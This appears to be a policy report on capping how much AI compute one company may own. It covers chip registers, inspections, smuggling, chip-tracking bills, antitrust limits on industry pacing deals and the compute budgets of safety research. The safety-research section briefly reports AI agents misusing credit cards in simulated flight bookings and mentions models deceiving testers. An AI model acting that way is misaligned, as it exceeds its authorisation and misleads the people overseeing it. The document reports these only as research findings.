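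Requiring companies to report how much compute they hold is the tool closest to ready for use. It needs no new technology, and CoreWeave's filings show that a large company can publish its GPU count and stay in business. Ordinary financial accounts are not enough, because hyperscalers do not disclose how much of their capital spending goes to AI chips. If a company refused to file, the law could let the regulator assume the highest outside estimate. For DeepMind that would be 16% of operating compute, which would give Google a strong reason to supply the real figure.

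Returns do little about companies that never file, or about chips that no filer admits to having.

### A register from factory to scrap

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, and sorted their measures by purpose. Some measures bring newly made chips into a monitored system, some find existing chips outside it, and some stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work. An ownership cap has little need for the third group, because it limits how much compute a company owns, not how the company uses it. The regulator could therefore do without the most intrusive measures, such as rerunning part of a developer's training to check that the developer reported it truthfully.

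A register would list each new chip when it left the factory and record whenever it was sold, moved or scrapped. Seven of the eight proposals include a register of chip locations. A register is practical because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need.

According to *The Closing Window*, chips that manufacturers have already sold are considerably harder to track than new production. Rapid growth would shrink this problem. If the world's stock tripled every year, as it did in 2025, a register of every new chip and no older ones would cover two-thirds of the total after one year and almost nine-tenths after two.

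The register would have to track chips through several owners. Nvidia often sells to server makers and distributors and records the revenue when they receive the chips, so its books may not show where the chips end up. Every reseller would have to report who bought the chips, just as people who sell a car must report its new keeper in many countries. The register would also have to account for scrapping. Epoch AI had to assume that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 fleet during 2023. If the register kept counting scrapped chips, the total would be too high, and a company with new chips would appear to have a smaller share than it did.

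Koopmanschap and Barten think chip tracking is technically feasible today. They did not examine the legal and commercial obstacles, which may be harder.

### Checks on cloud customers

Cloud companies could identify their customers as banks do, by finding out who ultimately owns each one. This would catch a developer that rented through several subsidiaries, if the regulator combined the reports from all the cloud companies. Only two of the eight proposals include such checks.

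The largest rental contracts are the easiest to check, because a cloud company knows who pays it a billion dollars a month. Contracts with resellers are harder to check. If a small cloud company rents its chips to Microsoft, it may not know which of Microsoft's customers uses them, so each company in the chain would have to report who rents from it.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced new requirements for neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. According to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026), they must use a tool to verify who and where their chips' users are. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, describes the tool, Fleet Intelligence, as a way for neoclouds outside the United States to prove where the GPUs are. The difference matters for a cap because a chip's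 location does not reveal who is renting it.

### Satellites and electricity

Large data centres are easy to spot from above, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, when nobody is trying to hide them. In one test, an automated classifier missed four data centres, all below that size. They warn that their threshold rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

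Utility records can reveal a large, steady demand for power, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similar demand. The records are therefore more useful for checking a known site than for finding an unknown one.

Overlooking a small site matters much less for an ownership cap than for a treaty meant to prevent any dangerous training run. A company would need 160 sites of 10,000 H100e each to reach 10% of the world's operating compute.

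The greater weakness of satellite images is that they don't show who owns the chips inside a building. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, Epoch AI had located the sites of about 15% of the world's AI compute, but had traced 78% of it to an owner. This comparison slightly understates what satellites can find, since the site survey covered only the largest data centres. Still, sales records and accounts are better evidence of ownership. Satellite images are most useful for finding a large building that nobody has reported.

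### Site inspections

Inspectors can compare the chips at a site with the register without looking at every chip. If 5% of the chips were unregistered, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample must be drawn from the whole site, so inspectors need the right to enter every room.

Audits also need to come with little warning. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises a US bill on chip tracking for allowing "periodic" audits instead of requiring random or short-notice ones. Rehman has no legal training, but this criticism does not require it.

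Private inspections work only while the customer cooperates. Nvidia has been investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, smuggled chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. A regulator could punish a company for refusing an inspection, at least in the regulator's own country.

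### What smuggling shows

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls. Its median estimate of Chinese customers' total official purchases of Nvidia compute since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, so they may have got more from smugglers than from Nvidia.

Several kinds of evidence suggest that chip smuggling is extensive. The US Justice Department has accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth at least $500 million, and perhaps as much as $2.5 billion. Megaspeed allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).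 But he said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

The top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom, which makes it a poor basis for enforcement. The width of the range also shows how quickly sales records lose their usefulness once chips leave official channels.

Most smuggled chips seem to pass through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia, so smuggling is not evidence that Google or Microsoft could hide chips in the same way. Epoch AI assumes, without direct proof, that none of the sales Nvidia attributes to its biggest customers went to China. Smuggling has little effect on the world total, because Nvidia recorded the original sale.

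### Location checks and the chip-tracking bills

Timing a chip's reply to a signal from a trusted computer can help to show where the chip is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Using several such computers could narrow the area further. This method can distinguish a chip in Texas from one in Shanghai, but it can't distinguish between neighbouring data centres owned by different companies.

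Accounts differ on whether location checks are ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm it.

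Nvidia's recent actions make Foster's account more believable, but tracking is not yet widespread. AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence runs on more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if those were all GB300s, their compute would equal only about 2% of what Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia has also declined to say whether the tool can prevent smuggling.

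The Chip Security Act is close to passing. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills that lawmakers want in the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes the original report). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval the bills needed to join the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century but had not yet passed this one.

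| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips |

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could choose among roughly four kinds of mechanism, including audits and location signals, and could require only techniques already feasible when the bill became law, so it might require only paperwork.

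Even the strictest version would do little for a compute cap. It covers exported chips, so it would leave out Colossus in Memphis and Amazon's campus in Indiana. It is also meant to show which country a chip is in, while a cap depends on which company has it. A lease can transfer 300,000 H100e from one company to another without moving any chips. The inventories could still be a useful start for a register.

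### Domestic and international caps

Accountants can do most of the checking for a cap on large companies in one country, because these companies are few, have audited books, and lease or buy chips through contracts that courts can enforce. The regulator could start with returns and audits, add a register for new chips, and use satellite images and inspections to catch serious omissions, without needing location checks.

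Enforcing a share cap also requires knowing the world's total compute, which a domestic regulator cannot audit. Most of the world's AI compute comes from chips that American companies designed, so the regulator could work out most of the total by asking those companies for their sales figures. It would have to estimate the output of Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

An international cap would be far harder to check, because some governments might hide chips themselves. *The Closing Window* warns that states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres and may stockpile chips before an agreement begins. Smuggled chips may also have no formal records for investigators to follow. A government that reports honestly would still have to convince its rivals that it has hidden nothing.

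Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that investigators could trace most of the world's chips, leaving around a million H100e without a known owner. That would be about 5% of all compute sold. If one organisation had all of it, it would reach Greg Jensen's threshold for closer supervision but not a 10% cap. The estimate is rough, and Epoch AI's upper figure for smuggling into China is higher. Koopmanschap and Barten also think nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. An international ownership cap could still work if a few such sites existed, but a treaty against dangerous training runs might not.

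### Trade secrets and security

Companies will object that their chip counts are trade secrets, and some details are. A developer's orders for next year can reveal when it plans to train a new model, and a cloud company's contracts show what each customer pays. Totals are harder to defend as secrets. CoreWeave has published its GPU count, Amazon has announced that it deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, and OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity.

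A register would also tempt spies and thieves, since it would list where the world's most valuable computers are and how many each site has. The regulator could store site addresses separately from companies' totals and let few people see both. Inspectors could count chips without logging in to them, because the regulator doesn't need to see a developer's models, data or code to enforce a cap.

For the same reason, the law should not require chips to have a remote off switch. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include such switches, which make sense if a treaty has to stop a dangerous AI system quickly. But a company over an ownership cap can sell chips or end a lease over several months, so a remote switch would add little. A hacker who gained control of the switch could also shut down services that hospitals and banks rely on.

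Too much secrecy would make the cap hard to trust. The regulator could keep the detailed returns confidential but name every company above the screen and publish its share, rounded to the nearest percentage point. Researchers could compare those shares with their own estimates and question any large differences.

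## Applying a cap to firms already above it, and the alternatives

At the end of 2025, Google owned a quarter of the world's compute and would have been the only company over a 20% cap. Several companies would have exceeded a 5% cap. The law could make those companies sell chips, freeze their holdings until others catch up, exempt what they already own, or restrict only their acquisitions. Because the world's compute grows so quickly, a short freeze can achieve most of what a forced sale would, with much less disruption.

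### Forced sales and freezes

To get down to 20% by selling chips, Google would have to find buyers for 1 million H100e, somewhat more than CoreWeave's fleet. Oracle, CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic could probably absorb that between them, and the hardware could stay where it is if Google sold entire data centres. But almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e are TPUs, which need different software from Nvidia's GPUs. Google's GPUs, about 1 million H100e, would be the easiest to sell, but selling them would leave cloud customers who need GPUs with one fewer supplier.

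A forced sale under a 5% cap would be chaotic. The five hyperscalers could together keep at most 25%, so they would have to sell at least 46% of the world's compute. No buyer could end up with more than 5%, so the sale would need at least ten buyers, even if none already owned chips. Sellers facing a deadline would get poor prices, but chips also lose value while sellers wait. New chips offer about 30% more performance per dollar each year, so a chip that takes a year to sell loses nearly a quarter of its value.

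A freeze would stop Google from adding compute while everyone else caught up. The table starts from the end of 2025, with Google at 5 million H100e and the rest of the world at 15 million.

| Cap | Amount Google would have to sell | Length of a freeze if others triple their compute each year | Length of a freeze if others double it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 million H100e | 3 months | 5 months |
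| 10% | 3 million H100e | 12 months | 19 months |
| 5% | 4 million H100e | 20 months | 32 months |

The estimates in the lower two rows are optimistic, because a 10% or 5% cap would probably also freeze other hyperscalers, which account for much of everyone else's growth. A drafter who wants a low limit could start at 20% and lower it in published steps, so that companies can plan their orders. Unlike the Wells Fargo freeze, whose end depended on the bank reforming its management, a freeze under the cap would end automatically.

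The effect of exempting existing holdings depends on whether the law exempts an amount of compute or a share of the total. If it exempts Google's 5 million H100e, Google can't add more until the market grows enough to bring its share down to 20%, and the exemption soon becomes irrelevant. If it exempts Google's 25% share, Google can keep growing with the market while every other company has to stop at 20%. Either way, the law should base the exemption on holdings at a date before anyone proposed it, or companies will rush to buy chips before it takes effect.

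A limit that applies only to mergers, like the one on bank deposits, would let Google order as many chips as it could afford. Such a limit would probably have done little to stop the hyperscalers' share from rising to 71%. It would matter more if companies started buying their suppliers. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson worries that a company could gain control of a chokepoint in AI's supply chain through acquisitions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A fixed limit on mergers could also work faster than a lawsuit. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that antitrust enforcement after the fact cannot keep up with technology markets.

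Ferguson thinks competition among model developers is healthy. According to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, likewise said in March that concentration was not a problem "right now" and pointed to at least five leading developers. This is evidence about models, but we can infer little from it about who owns the chips, since two of the leading developers rent nearly all of theirs.

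### What happens to investment

West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend about $700 billion over the year. By October their plans added up to as much as $740 billion, including up to $205 billion from Google's parent, Alphabet, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026).

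At that rate, a three-month freeze on Google would affect up to about $50 billion of spending. Much of that spending could continue, because Google could keep constructing buildings and power connections and take delivery of the chips later. It could also keep making TPUs and sell them to companies such as Anthropic. A forced sale would do more lasting damage, since a company that expects to lose its chips has little reason to buy them. A limit only on mergers would barely affect spending on new data centres and might increase it, because building would be the only way left to grow.

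Any cap could also make borrowing more expensive. West cites a Morgan Stanley projection that the big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash. A lender that repossesses chips wants to sell them to whoever pays most, and a cap would exclude some of the richest buyers. Lenders might then charge more, including to the smaller companies that a cap is meant to help. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it for AI chips.

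### Losing the lead to foreign rivals

Opponents of a national cap can argue that foreign companies would keep growing while American ones stopped. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a pause in AI development partly for this reason. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

The objection is weak against a 20% cap. If Google's extra million H100e disappeared, the five American hyperscalers would still own about 13 million, compared with just over 1 million for all Chinese companies combined. In practice, other American companies would probably buy most of Google's extra chips.

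A low cap is more vulnerable to Chinese competition. China's government could direct its companies to combine their chips in one project of just over 1 million H100e. Under a 20% cap, the largest American company could still have about four times as much, but under a 5% cap, no American company could own more than the Chinese project. Smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad would give China still more compute. The United States could respond by combining several companies' compute, but that would create the kind of centralised project that a cap is supposed to prevent.

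Amodei replies to fears about China that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses this reply in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and both recommend tighter controls on chips. They are defending a slowdown in AI development, which would use up more of that lead than moving chips from one American company to another. Their argument therefore supports a high cap at least as well as it supports a slowdown.

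The law should cover any company that serves American customers, wherever it is based. Otherwise a foreign cloud company could take the business that an American one had to turn away.

Ownership data can show how much compute would remain American-owned under a cap, but not how companies would respond. No country has capped compute, and the precedents from spectrum, television and banking provide little evidence about foreign competition.

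### Buying failing rivals in a crash

A crash would put more pressure on the cap than its introduction would. Wheeler compares AI with the American railroads, and the history supports his warning. Fortune (2026) reports that railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, with spending peaking at nearly 5% of GDP. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* adds that seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track by the early 1900s, after J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised bankrupt lines.

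Technology companies used to pay for their data centres from profits, which made investors think AI was safer. The companies' growing use of debt weakens that reassurance. The AI Now Institute points out that the largest cloud owners can still survive losses that would bankrupt a smaller company. Princeton CITP thinks AI could also stay concentrated without a crash if the biggest owners remain profitable. The railroads had no ownership cap, so their history shows the danger but not whether a cap would have prevented it.

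Suppose three cloud companies the size of CoreWeave, each with about 4% of the world's compute, failed in a crash. If a company at a 20% cap could buy all three under a rescue exemption like the one for failing banks, it would have almost 33% and keep it after the crash. A stricter exemption, like the one in the House banking bill, would apply only if no sound buyer below the limit had made an acceptable bid. That would work well after a single failure. But in a general crash, smaller companies would struggle to borrow too, so the regulator might have to grant the exemption every time.

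Letting a company over the cap temporarily operate the chips, but not buy them, would avoid this, but the regulator would find it hard to end the arrangement on time. Chips lose about 12% of their value in six months, so creditors will want to sell quickly to the richest buyer. The regulator could resist that pressure more easily by selling the data centres one at a time, or by letting lenders take them over and rent them out.

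The government could also buy some of the chips cheaply for a public cloud. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse to rescue large technology companies. Buying chips from a bankrupt company at market price is different from rescuing its shareholders, but overpaying would make the purchase more like a rescue.

### Rules without a ceiling

**Closer supervision.** Jensen's 5% line would apply only to the largest holders of compute, but others want broader supervision of AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. It would begin with voluntary reviews of new models and might later control access to the market. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, prefers an international forum modelled on the UN's nuclear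 agency.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that critics fear such rules would entrench the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and security teams to comply. A size threshold would largely address this concern by exempting start-ups. Supervision can reveal secret loyalties or unsafe practices that a cap would miss, but only if the supervisor can keep up with the company's technology.

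**A charge that rises with size**, like the surcharge on large banks, would make growth more expensive without forbidding it. For example, a company might pay nothing on its first 10% of the world's compute, a tenth of the chips' rental value on holdings between 10% and 20%, and three-tenths on anything above that. Google, at 25%, would pay an average of a tenth across its fleet but three-tenths on each additional chip. Companies would gain little from dropping just below a threshold, because crossing it would raise the charge only on the chips above it.

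A charge also does less harm than a cap if very large fleets turn out to be much more efficient, because their owners can pay and keep growing. But this is a serious weakness if the danger is a takeover, because a company that expects AI to make it enormously rich might pay almost any charge.

**Separating clouds from models.** Sitaraman and Narechania, in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, suggest keeping cloud companies out of businesses such as model development. They think separation is easier to enforce than a duty of fair treatment, because the regulator only has to check whether a company is in a forbidden business.

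AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* includes a stronger version, in which big technology companies would have to sell their cloud businesses. If Google did so, the new cloud company might still own a quarter of the world's compute, with DeepMind as one of its customers. Separation would protect Anthropic from having to rent compute from a competitor, but it would not make ownership less concentrated or stop DeepMind from renting more.

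**Duties to serve rivals fairly.** A cloud owner could keep its AI developer but would have to offer everyone the same published prices and terms. Sitaraman and Narechania note that regulators may need to control the prices too. Otherwise an owner could charge everyone the same very high price, since its own developer's payments would stay within the company. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, extend the concern to companies that build applications, whose prospects depend on who controls the infrastructure. Fair access would do little to limit an owner's political influence or prevent it from running a secret project on its own chips.

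**Public compute.** A government cloud would add another large owner. Sitaraman and Narechania expect competition between public and private clouds to keep prices down and quality up. A public cloud would have needed 1 million H100e to hold 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and 3 million a year later if the total tripled again. A much smaller one would not rival Google, but it could still help universities and safety researchers.

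If the aim is to stop one developer from getting far ahead, none of these rules reliably replaces a limit on how much compute it can use.

### Limits the companies agree among themselves

AI companies have proposed their own limits, mainly on how fast they develop AI. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that every developer thinks it would lose too much by slowing down alone.

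In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He thought an extra year or two to work on safety before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026), Altman promised to adopt one of Amodei's proposals and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

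American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent even a pause with outside verification. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption.

The companies have a reasonable case for more legal certainty. The 2025 paper *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* describes real concern inside AI companies that cooperating on safety could attract antitrust scrutiny. Regulators can give an opinion on a planned agreement, but Just Security notes that this often takes months. It also argues that antitrust fears have prevented a joint response to adversarial distillation, in which outsiders copy a model's abilities by training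 another model on its answers.

US officials doubt the companies' motives. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" means protecting a business from competitors. Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

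Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei proposed slowing the race while Anthropic was winning it. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had answered a similar charge in August by saying that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". Both points can be true, because a slowdown can cost the leader revenue and still protect its lead. If every developer's compute grew at the same agreed rate, their relative sizes would not change. A share cap would instead stop the largest company first and let the others catch up.

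Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which engineers unsuccessfully defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Guidance seems a better choice than an exemption for sharing safety research or warnings about attacks. It offers less protection for an agreement to slow down, because the purpose of that agreement is to restrict progress.

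On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

A compute cap written into law would not need an antitrust exemption, because companies obeying a law are not making a deal with competitors. Their detailed returns would still need to stay confidential, since rivals could use them to coordinate. Amodei's November essay also turns to legislation and proposes speed limits on AI that improves itself, but its five principles do not include a limit on compute ownership.

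## How much compute safety research needs

At the end of 2025, a 10% cap on use would have let one developer run 1.6 million of the 16 million H100e in operation. That is slightly more than Google DeepMind used and about 8% less than OpenAI used. One percent of that allowance is 16,000 H100e. 16,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is ordinary for training, can perform 10²⁵ operations (the European Union's threshold for systemic risk) in 18 days and 10²⁶ in six months. Most published safety experiments use far less compute than that.

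### What each kind of research uses

Theory needs almost no compute, and experiments on small models need very little. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied why training a model to behave badly in one subject can make it behave badly in others. They produced this effect by training a model with only half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on harmful advice. One GPU is enough for a model that small.

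Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal activity to work out what it is computing. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project (2024) trained hundreds of sparse autoencoders, smaller networks that separate this activity into more understandable parts. The project used just over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or about 6 × 10²² operations, and stored about 20 million gigabytes of internal activity. The models it examined were much smaller than frontier models, which would take more compute to study.

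Testing models and agents mostly means running them many times. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran AI agents on 21,730 tasks for about $40,000. Most of the tasks measured ability, but the logs also recorded agents misusing credit cards in simulated flight bookings. Rare failures are more expensive to find. A tester needs about 3 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a million runs. At the same average cost, those runs would cost $5.5 million, enough to rent 16,000 H100s for about a week if each rents for $2 an hour.

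Some safety questions require training a model from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology from the training data makes models harder to misuse. Training each 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes roughly 2 × 10²² operations.

Research by AI agents could use far more than any of these. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Between 13 and 20 July 2026, AI-driven work used about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That figure covers all AI-driven research, and safety work may have been only a small part of it.

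| Kind of research | Example | Approximate scale | Number of H100s needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-model experiments | Emergent misalignment | 0.5 billion parameters | Less than 1 |
| Interpretability | Gemma Scope | 6 × 10²² operations | 60 |
| Testing agents | Holistic Agent Leaderboard | $40,000 | 27, at $2 an hour |
| Retraining | Deep Ignorance | 2 × 10²² operations per model | 22 per model |
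| Research by AI agents | Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 12% of research and development compute | Probably tens of thousands, for all subjects |

These figures show how much compute researchers used, which may be less than they needed, because a university team with 60 GPUs designs experiments that fit on 60 GPUs. Published papers also leave out failed attempts and much of the work inside companies. The table is therefore good evidence that useful safety research can be done with little compute, but poor evidence that more compute wouldn't help much.

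### Total compute, connected compute and access

People who say that safety research needs compute may mean many chips, many chips in one place, or permission to study a frontier model. An ownership cap affects each of these differently.

Testing and agent-run research need many chips in total, but the chips can be far apart because each run is largely independent. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* similarly predicts that using more compute to run models for customers, rather than to train them, would reduce the need for power-intensive data centres. A cap on total holdings therefore limits testing and agent-run research, but a cap on cluster size barely affects them.

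Retraining a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so researchers want them in one place. An ownership cap lets a developer put all its permitted chips at one site. The treaty ceilings of 5,000 to 50,000 H100s per system would restrict this work much more.

Interpretability requires access to the model's internals. Even a university with 100,000 H100s could not inspect a closed model without its developer's permission. Some monitoring requires the same access. OpenAI uses classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it produces each token, which an outsider who sees only the model's answers cannot do.

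Even researchers with privileged access can face limits on what they publish, and more chips would not remove those limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

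Marciniak warns that research groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier models. A cap would help these groups only if it made chips cheaper to rent or if someone set chips aside for them.

Safety researchers also need secure computing systems. After a security incident in 2026 involving the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI paused many research jobs until it could move them to better-protected systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company moved safety and alignment work first. During those weeks, OpenAI was short of secure systems, and owning more chips would not have fixed that.

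### What research on training methods can tell us

Barnett's study of 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, is the best evidence on how research copes with scarce hardware. He took the innovations from the papers behind Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three earlier models in the same families. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware.

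The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on eight older GPUs. A single H100 could repeat the work in little more than a day. Barnett found that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations, and that about half needed no more operations than training GPT-2 did.

Those requirements are rising quickly. Excluding innovations that needed almost no operations, the number of operations needed grew about 2.5-fold each year, and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold. Both grew much faster than chips' performance per dollar, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. A safety budget of 16,000 H100e could support 16 projects of that size at once.

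Barnett's figures could be too low because they leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and secret methods at companies such as OpenAI. They could also be too high, since the researchers had little reason to save compute when it was plentiful and might have found experiments that used less under a strict limit.

None of the 36 innovations was a safety method, and safety research differs from work on training methods in two ways. A better training method usually lowers the error rate or speeds up training even in a small model. But a small model may be unable to deceive its testers, so an experiment on one cannot show whether a method prevents deception in a frontier model. Researchers can also show that a training method works by succeeding with it once, but to show that a model is safe, they have to look for failures in that particular model.

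Safety research may need less compute because much of it concerns post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves. Barnett notes that these stages have generally used much less compute than pretraining. That gap is shrinking as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

### What companies spend on safety

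Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in the July snapshot, EconoTimes reports. Its share of the company's total compute is smaller, because the total includes compute used to serve customers. Gan (2026) uses Anthropic's accounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* to estimate that serving paying customers took at most 27% to 38% of the company's compute spending. If all the rest went to research, safety got roughly 4% of total compute. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the rest must have gone to free users and the company's own everyday use of AI.

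Four per cent of the compute Anthropic used in December 2025 would be about 48,000 H100e, enough to repeat Gemma Scope's calculations in under an hour if the work could be divided perfectly. But the 6% comes from one week and relies on the company's own definition of safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also says the company would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated on slowing down.

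Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. It is harder to verify how much goes to safety, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful, for example by teaching it to follow instructions reliably. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition that counts some harmless work as capability research to avoid missing work that speeds up AI. That is sensible for a rule meant to slow AI down, but it would understate how much compute goes to safety.

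*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job by its purpose and publish the totals. In its example, a company that slows down cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers, leaving 29% for everything else, including safety. A regulator could use such figures to see whether companies responded to a cap by cutting compute for safety.

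OpenAI's best-known promise shows why the wording of a safety budget matters. In July 2023, it announced a team called Superalignment, which would try to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) quotes the promise to give this effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date".

About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never gave it that compute. They said the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for GPUs, although it never came close to using 20%. Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

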